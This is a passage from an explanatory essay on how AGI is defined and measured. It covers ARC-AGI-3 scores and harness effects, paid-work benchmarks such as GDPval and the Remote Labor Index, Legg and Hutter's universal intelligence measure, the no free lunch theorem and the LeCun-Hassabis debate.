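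In the games, experience is easy to measure by counting moves. A system's score on a level is the number of moves in the human baseline divided by the number the system took, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 100, it scores 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games partly reflects how it chose them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation could include it if at least two finished every level. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average tester scored 48%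 on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but 48% is much more believable than a score above 90%, given how the foundation chose the games and the baseline.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a best score of 0.37%, from before the foundation eased its human baseline.) Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these results come from the foundation's own minimal harness, which gives every company's model the same interface.

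ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, and got 99.9%. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. With the adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses the record of a game when it gets too long. At the end of October 2026, the news site EconoTimes was still reporting both figures. The full results depend on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

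| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's parameters are the same in both columns, so training can't explain the gap. Most of the missing 37 points probably come from Astra losing track of its earlier reasoning, since it can evidently work out the games when it keeps track. Consistent with this, the table shows that extra reasoning helps a great deal when the model has to work out the game again at every move, and hardly at all when it doesn't. Unexpectedly, the standard harness gives half the score at low effort that it gives with no reasoning. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible notes, which are kept for the next move.

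OpenAI had made a similar complaint in July. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves from the context window. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

It matters whether a harness preserves the model's own thinking or adds a person's. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for Opus 4.6 around three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score on a different game stayed at 0%. The harness's designers had done part of the learning. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The Provider Adapter meets that criterion.

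The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, a very large improvement. Much of the launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores come from different harnesses, so the gap between them doesn't show how much better Astra is than earlier models. The 99.9% score also isn't evidence of lasting memory, because the games only test whether a model remembers what happened earlier in the same game.

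The adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but the standard harness is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, though that view depends partly on whether a harness counts as part of the system. It now publishes both scores.

### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

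With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said on OpenAI's launch page that this was effectively human parity on the benchmark, but the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that. Every game has fixed rules, gives the same result for the same move and has a definite way to win. Someone learning to run a shop or calm a frightened patient has none of these advantages. ARC Prize designs its tests around things that people learn easily and machines don't, so a low score is good evidence of a gap, but a high score doesn't rule out gaps outside the test.

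The 99.9% run also cost more per game than the human testers did. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. Chollet's formula leaves out such costs, although his paper suggests that a definition could also include efficiency in computing, time and energy.

### When practice looks like transfer

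Transfer means using what was learned in one domain to perform better or learn faster in another. A sceptic can object that very broad training produces the same scores without transfer. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how this could work for the older puzzles. A company asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, a private puzzle is unlikely to differ much from one the model has practised. This training in effect builds Chollet's lookup table, with ways of reasoning stored in place of moves.

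The foundation believes that this happened with its first two tests, whether or not the companies intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning record in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in the grids to ARC's colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much seeing them helped.

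There are similar doubts about ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used.

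The foundation has a reasonable reply. It made the private games different from the public ones and checked that no two games were so alike that one short program could solve both. Its analysts also watched the models play and saw that Astra invented a shorthand for each game's objects and rules, which it used to plan several moves ahead. A model that was just recalling moves would not need this shorthand. However, the foundation can't compare its games with any practice games a company has generated for itself.

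Both sides seem partly right under Chollet's formula. Relevant practice counts as priors, so later learning is still real but less impressive than it looks from the number of moves. People have priors too, and Chollet's 2019 paper recommends comparing only systems with similar ones. It also advises against using such a test on AI systems that start with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. That rule is hard to apply to language models trained on much of what people have written, because nobody knows how much of that text is relevant to a puzzle game. The distinction between prior practice and new learning may make no practical difference for tasks close to the training data, but it matters for tasks that nobody thought to generate, which are the most important ones under the learning standard.

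### Twenty hours or seventeen years

The same question came up in November 2026 in an argument about driving. An Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, which he had worked on with Claude. Elon Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who doubts that any intelligence is truly general, replied that there were still no level-5 cars, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could drive. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of training data. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), one reader answered that the 17-year-old technically had 17 years of training.

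In Chollet's terms, the 20 hours are experience and the 17 years are priors. His formula adds the two together, so the reader is right that learning to drive takes more than the 20 hours. LeCun would probably agree. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* explains his view that teenagers learn to drive quickly because they already have an internal model of the physical world and know what will happen if they steer into a wall.

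Even so, 17 years is not much training by a machine's standards. It comes to about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours is 10,000 times as many. The teenager had spent hardly any of those hours driving. What they learned from walking, cycling and watching traffic carried over to the car, and LeCun thinks machines lack this kind of transfer.

His comparison is weaker in the standard it sets for success, because a teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a beginner, while a level-5 car has to cope with any road and weather that a person could handle. Another reader pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying customers. A fairer test would take a system that drives well in one country, move it to one where people drive on the other side of the road, and compare how much practice it needs with how much a teenager needs after the same move.

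## General as economic competence: how much paid work a system can do

Under the economic standard, a driver who gets passengers to their destination is competent at the job, however much practice the driver needed. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, asked in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) whether thinking machines would reduce the need for human toil and so cause unemployment. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation, with an "employment test" (quoted at length in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI.

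Nilsson's sample of jobs includes computer programmer and paralegal, but also roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied that humans do all of them, so human-level AI should too.

He also cared how machines became able to do these jobs. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote a passage in which he argues for general-purpose systems that people could teach, rather than a special program for each job. The switchboard with a thousand narrow programs might do well on his test, but it isn't what he wanted people to build.

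OpenAI's Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered on its release that April, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter requires better work than a human's, whereas Nilsson's test required only acceptable work. It also sets a threshold, while Nilsson's fraction can rise a little every year. Unlike Nilsson's test, it doesn't require the systems to learn, and because it says "systems", the switchboard would qualify if it needed little supervision. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a newer statement of principles focuses more on the present.

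Paid work is an appealing measure partly because the alternatives are awkward. Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a detailed system for measuring it, and took Nilsson's goal as the best one they could agree on. The Turing test turned out to reward the wrong things. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* reports that programs in the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran the test, had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. Payment also shows that someone wanted the result, and governments already publish lists of occupations, so AI developers don't have to make up their own.

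### Most of what?

Suppose an economy has 100 workers:

| | Workers | Pay each | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 60 | $20,000 | $1.2 million |
| Office workers | 30 | $60,000 | $1.8 million |
| Programmers | 10 | $200,000 | $2.0 million |

A system that outperforms the office workers and the programmers covers two of the three occupations, 40% of workers and 76% of wages. A robot that outperforms only the carers covers 60% of workers and 24% of wages. The office system therefore does "most" of the work when measured by wages or occupations, but the robot does when measured by number of workers.

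Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, weights jobs by pay. His test for "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, is whether AI is good enough to get hired for half of all "money-weighted" jobs (Fletcher and Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*). The office system would pass, but a system that could only replace the programmers would reach 40% and fail.

Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" is just as vague, since it could mean the best person at a task, an average one or someone picked at random. If a system writes better code than six of the ten programmers, it outperforms the typical programmer but not the best one. Its maker could use the typical programmer as the standard and count all $2 million of the programmers' pay as pay for work the system can do, while a critic could use the best programmer and count none of it.

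### GDPval: would an expert prefer the machine's work?

OpenAI's own test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), selects occupations by economic size. It covers the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. From each sector, it takes the five or so occupations with the largest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

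Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list and international standards. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Another expert in the same occupation grades the model's work by comparing it with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie.

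In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons against professionals. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). With the same share of ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 57% (43% wins and 14% ties). So GPT-5.2 Pro was already ahead of the professionals on these tasks, which is the standard the Charter sets.

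The result has limits even for these occupations. Two human experts agree on which piece of work is better only 71% of the time. Presentation also affects their verdict. Patwardhan and colleagues found stray black squares in more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced. A prompt telling the model to check its work removed them, and its win rate rose by five points. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. An employee who does better work than a colleague three times out of four may still be fired if the fourth report contains invented figures.

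### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on projects that freelancers have already completed. Scale AI says it chose freelance projects because each is self-contained and comes with a brief and a price. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects worth about $144,000 in total. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system gets the brief and the client's files, and three evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

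| Date | Best system | Projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch report on the ranking of 10 November. Fable 5.2 is far ahead of the others. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, which works out to 51 and 50 projects.

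Better testing conditions explain some of the rise. Brand and Burnham note that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the right software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July each project could run for 24 hours, with a second AI agent criticising the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But the model also matters a great deal. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8% under much the same conditions, though Fable 5 had a bigger budget.

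The first results also differ depending on whether they are measured by projects completed or money earned. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, because it succeeded mostly on cheap ones. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 compared with $1,180.

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although both are meant to measure economically valuable work. The difference is probably due more to the kind of work. GDPval is mostly research and writing, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects such as an animated advertisement, a song arranged for particular instruments or a 3D model of a pair of earbuds. Project length is an unlikely explanation, since the Center for AI Safety finds that success on its index doesn't fall as projects take humans longer. Any estimate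 of the percentage of paid work that AI can do therefore depends on which work is considered typical.

Grading this kind of work is expensive, and automated judges can't yet replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

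### Partial credit for using a computer

A lot of office work consists of operating software, which OSWorld 2.0 tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) repeats this figure but doesn't give the scoring rule. What the score means depends on that rule, because such benchmarks can give credit only for finished tasks or partial credit for some of the steps.

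Suppose a test asks systems to file 100 expense claims, each of which takes ten steps. One system files 72 claims and completes none of the steps for the rest, while another completes seven steps of every claim but never files one. They score 72% and 70% if each completed step earns credit, but 72% and 0% if only filed claims count.

The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit in its main score, but it also publishes a rating based on which of two systems came closer to finishing a project. In 2025 this rating showed newer models steadily improving, even though nearly all of them still failed nearly every project. Partial credit reveals this kind of progress, but it can greatly exaggerate how much work an employer could hand over to a system.

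### Why doing the tasks is not doing the job

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The group also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. A year earlier, the two dates were 2060 and 2164.

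A gap of 69 years is very strange, because if machines could do every task, it's hard to see what work would keep people in any occupation until the next century. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since the survey questions were about what would be feasible, not what would be used. The wording probably explains much of it. "Every task" may make people think of things a computer could do, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and nursery teachers. The gap is better evidence of a difference in how people judge jobs and tasks than of a decades-long delay in automating jobs.

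Still, there are good reasons to think jobs are harder than these benchmark tasks. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model everything it needs and nothing else, and it works alone until it delivers. Brand and Burnham contrast this with an office, where people go back and forth over what a client wants, follow company policies the client never mentions, and handle several projects at once. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions gave less context.

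Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week and AI can do the tasks that fill 32 of them, or 80%. If she needs eight hours to check its work, her current workload would take her 16 hours a week, so she could take on two and a half times as many clients. The firm would still need accountants, but it may well employ fewer of them. Brand and Burnham expect high benchmark scores to have this kind of effect, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

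### Work without a wage, and work with the hands

A definition based on paid work counts a nanny's work but not the same work done by the child's parents. It also leaves out volunteering and nursing a sick relative. This is a limited problem for the definition, because a machine that could do the nanny's job could presumably do much of what the parents do. It's a more serious problem for measures that weight work by wages, since a low wage is a poor guide to how hard work is to automate or how much people need it.

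The definitions allow for physical work better than the tests do. Nilsson's list includes a lot of it, and the Charter doesn't exclude it. But GDPval leaves out manual tasks, and the Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform it draws on. In the economy of 100 workers, neither test would cover the 60 carers, so a system could get a perfect score on both and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

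### What happens when prices fall

Suppose AI makes office work and programming ten times cheaper, and people buy the same amount of both. Work that used to earn $3.8 million now earns $380,000, while care still earns $1.2 million. The system's share of the total falls from 76% to 24%, even though it does the same work. Measured by money, it no longer does "most" economically valuable work, because it lowered the price of the work it does.

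An evaluator can avoid this by fixing prices in advance, as Mazeika and colleagues do with a measure they call "autoflation". For each project in a fixed set, they take the lower of the freelancer's price and the cost of an acceptable AI version, then calculate the percentage by which the total bill falls. If AI can do four out of ten $200 projects for $50 each, the bill drops from $2,000 to $1,400, so autoflation is 30%. But a fixed set of projects gets out of date as people move into new kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues think a sufficiently general AI would follow them into the new jobs, unlike the electronic calculator, which automated the work of human calculators but couldn't do the jobs they trained for next. Whether it would depends on how well it can learn, so the economic standard needs some of what Chollet tries to measure.

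Some freelance prices already seem to be changing. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while the average revenue per contract fell 13%. The fall isn't universal, since OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

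### Demand, law and the case for paid work

Earnings and job losses can also be misleading measures of ability because they depend on many other things. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on an online shopping platform in a few months. Changing fashions or luck could make a brilliant system fail or a mediocre one succeed. Suleyman accepted that a human would still have to open the bank account, but that is a legal obstacle unrelated to the system's ability. The profit threshold in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depends on factors other than ability.

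Employment figures are also hard to interpret, because work can decline for reasons other than AI. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu, but the whole market fell by 19.1%, and AI may not account for all of either drop. The Netherlands had 62,000 fewer self-employed people than a year earlier, mainly because of a crackdown on employers who pass staff off as freelancers, Welingelichte Kringen reports.

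Patwardhan and colleagues therefore test what models can do instead of waiting for companies to use them. They point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption is a poor measure of what a new technology can already do. Testing models directly answers most of the objection about demand and regulation, but it relies on tests made up of neatly defined tasks.

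The best argument for the economic standard is that it measures something people have reason to care about. A machine that could do most paid work would change how people earn a living, whether or not anyone called it intelligent. It wouldn't necessarily leave everyone idle. Foresight Institute's essay appeals to the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with one that is worse, as long as their relative strengths differ. But the principle doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough for food and rent, and the essay also quotes the economist Robin Hanson's warning that machines might do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to live on.

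The standard is also easier to check than a claim about understanding, though not as easy as it first appears. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025, but high agreement was likely because almost every project failed, and evaluators who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. A similar agreement rate for Fable 5.2, which passes 41.3% of the time, would be much more convincing.

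Mann's test would deal directly with the gap between tasks and jobs. An AI agent does a job, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI. The employer has money at stake and judges the whole job, including the parts nobody thought to write down. But the test works only for jobs people can do remotely, so it would also leave out the 60 carers.

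## General as all possible problems, and whether humans are general

Tests of breadth, learning and employment all count only tasks that people do or could learn to do. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to remove that limit in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter had worked out a mathematical theory of ideal learning machines. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where "wide" means every environment a computer could simulate.

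### A score over every computable environment

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Legg and Hutter use rewards because nobody can count on explaining a goal to a machine in words, just as nobody can explain one to a rat, but food works for the rat. The environment might be a chess game or a slot machine, and it can involve chance as long as a program could calculate the odds. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. An agent π then gets the score

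Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, as in Chollet's definition, so it is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero and repeat. A long string of coin flips almost never has a description much shorter than itself.

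Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Some rule like this is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then gives 58. On intelligence tests the correct answer is 10, so people already earn marks for preferring simple patterns.

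Suppose there are only three environments, each a box with a left and a right button. The steady box rewards always pressing left, the alternating box rewards switching buttons every time, and the waltz box rewards repeating left, right, right. The shortest programs for these boxes are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, respectively (real ones would be longer). Agent A succeeds only with the steady box, and agent B only with the other two.

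| Box | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Waltz | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.5** | **0.375** |

A scores higher although B can do twice as many tasks. With equal weights of one third, B would score higher, at 0.67 to A's 0.33.

Adding more environments wouldn't make up for B's failure with the steady box. Legg and Hutter encode programs so that the weights add up to at most 1. If the steady box has a weight of 0.5, an agent that failed with it could score at most 0.5, even if it mastered every other environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this bias toward simple environments. Almost all environments have a K above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones with a K of 100 or less.

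The objection is correct, but it also applies to other formulas. Any weights that add up to a finite total must put nearly all of it on a finite number of environments and almost nothing on the infinitely many others. So anyone using such weights must choose which environments to favour, and not everyone accepts Occam's razor as the reason for favouring simple ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this way of weighting them.

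The formula does give sensible results in some familiar cases. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't work even the simplest button box. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. They would accept a huge table of ready-made answers if it worked in enough environments, whereas Chollet's definition gives no credit for built-in answers.

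Legg and Hutter are less sure how general people are. A person would quickly work out a button box, but they call the human brain quite specialised because much of it handles information from human senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, and say that finding out would require experiments.

### Why the score depends on a choice of machine

Nobody can calculate K in general, an obstacle Chollet's formula also faces. Calculating it would require ruling out every shorter program, which is impossible because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter therefore offer a definition rather than a test, though they suggest a test could be made by generating random programs, trying the agent in the environments the programs describe, and weighting each result by the program's length. Legg and Veness (2011)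 worked on approximating the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they say a computer can only approach it in the limit.

A harder problem is that a program's length depends on the machine it runs on. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a 10-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. On a machine where the steady, alternating and waltz boxes take 3, 1 and 2 bits, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.75.

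Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that the effect can be large, even for AIXI, Hutter's own theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, since it relies on K, but by definition it gets the highest possible score. The paper proved that after a change of machine, the same AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any fixed routine that a computer can follow, however stupid, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

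The proof uses a kind of environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some routine, such as always pressing left, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has a very short program and therefore an enormous weight. As a result, an agent that always presses left appears highly intelligent, while one that explores loses nearly all its reward.

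These machines are contrived, and in practice a researcher would choose a more natural one. But nobody has found an agreed way to tell which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", although the original paper had listed objectivity among the score's strengths. The score no longer depends on a human examiner's choice of subjects, but it still depends on the choice of machine used to measure the programs.

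### The no free lunch theorem

People often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, as proof that general intelligence is impossible. In its standard form, the theorem concerns problems with a finite number of options, each of which has one of a finite number of possible values. A search method tries one option at a time, never repeats one, and can use the values it has seen to choose what to try next. If every possible assignment of values to options counts equally, all search methods perform equally well on average. After any given number of tries, each possible sequence of values is as likely with one method as with another.

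Suppose a wood has four patches in a row, each with or without a mushroom, which makes 16 possible woods. Two foragers each have time to search two patches, and both start with patch 1. If Ann finds a mushroom there, she tries the adjacent patch 2, and if not, she tries patch 4 at the far end. Ben does the opposite. Across the 16 woods, each forager finds no mushrooms in 4 woods, one mushroom in 8 woods and two mushrooms in 4 woods. Ann's method is no better than Ben's because, when every wood is equally likely, finding a mushroom in patch 1 doesn't help predict what is in the other patches.

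Now suppose mushrooms grow in clumps, so they are always in either patches 1 and 2 or patches 3 and 4. If both cases are equally likely, Ann finds 1.5 mushrooms on average and Ben finds 0.5. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply here, because 14 of the 16 woods no longer occur.

Legg and Hutter answer critics who say the theorem rules out universal intelligence by pointing out that their average is not uniform, because its weights favour environments with simple patterns. The same reply applies to people and AI systems, which operate in a world where the recent past is a guide to the near future and similar things behave in similar ways.

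In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, Yann LeCun reads the theorems more loosely, to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. There are good reasons to believe this, but it differs from the theorems, which compare methods with one another and show that, averaged uniformly over all possible problems, even the best learner does no better than blind guessing.

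In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, use the theorem to dismiss any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but Ann's one rule works in any number of woods where mushrooms grow in clumps. The argument is stronger against a demand for top performance on every task. Legg and Hutter make no such demand, because their formula is a scale on which a system can have a middling score.

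### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered on X that he was "just plain incorrect". Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides, and Goldfeder and colleagues later set out LeCun's case at more length. It has three premises:

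1. People are good at only a tiny share of all possible tasks.
2. They feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.
3. An ability that covers only a tiny share of possible tasks isn't general.

LeCun's favourite evidence that people are limited is chess. He says humans are terrible at it because they can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player ever, is good only by human standards. But this is evidence about how well people do one task, rather than how many kinds of task they can learn. Carlsen loses to a computer, but he can also learn other games, languages and trades. People can learn chess even though none of their ancestors needed it to survive.

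LeCun has a better argument, which relies on counting. Suppose ten switches control a lamp, and a rule says which of their 1,024 combinations turn it on. There are 2^1,024 such rules, a number with 309 digits. Someone who learned a rule every second for a century would learn only about three billion. Nearly all the rules have no pattern, so learning one means memorising practically the whole list of answers. A person with pencil and paper could still write out the list for any one rule and follow it, but with a thousand switches, the list would need more entries than there are atoms in the visible universe. People can therefore handle only a tiny share of possible tasks, but so can any machine that anyone could build, so the argument can't show that humans are unusually narrow.

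The claim about blind spots also seems partly right. LeCun points out that calculating logarithm tables was once a career for a mathematician, and that science fiction writers used to test a robot's intelligence by asking it for an integral. Both turned out to be easy for computers, while things any cat can do are still hard for robots. So how difficult a task feels is a poor guide to how difficult it is. But people are aware of some of their limits. They discovered that bats navigate by echoes, and they proved the no free lunch theorem.

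Hassabis mainly attacks the third premise. He says LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal system, in Legg and Hutter's sense, would act intelligently in all computable environments. For Hassabis, a general system only has to be able, in theory, to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and today's large AI models both qualify because they are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program. He accepts that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the tasks it is learning.

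Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and say that even if it is, this hardly matters because a real person has finite time, memory and attention.

LeCun's side has the stronger argument. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory is also a Turing machine. It could try every possible program in turn and eventually solve any problem that has a computable solution and a way to check it, though the search might take billions of years. Few people would call that computer generally intelligent. LeCun reminds Manyika that the General Problem Solver's searches also took far too long.

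Hassabis also has an argument that doesn't depend on unlimited time. He finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Real people with ordinary memories achieved these things, which suggests that human learning extends far beyond the tasks that shaped it. A sceptic could answer that a list of successes leaves out everything people never managed to think of. The 747 also took thousands of people working with written records, so it may be better evidence for the generality of a civilisation than of a brain.

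Both sides largely agree about what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", and Hassabis agrees that Carlsen has limited time and memory. LeCun told Manyika that he objects to the word "general", and that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He and Hassabis disagree sharply about whether today's language models are on the path to such machines, but that disagreement has little to do with whether humans are "general".

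### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

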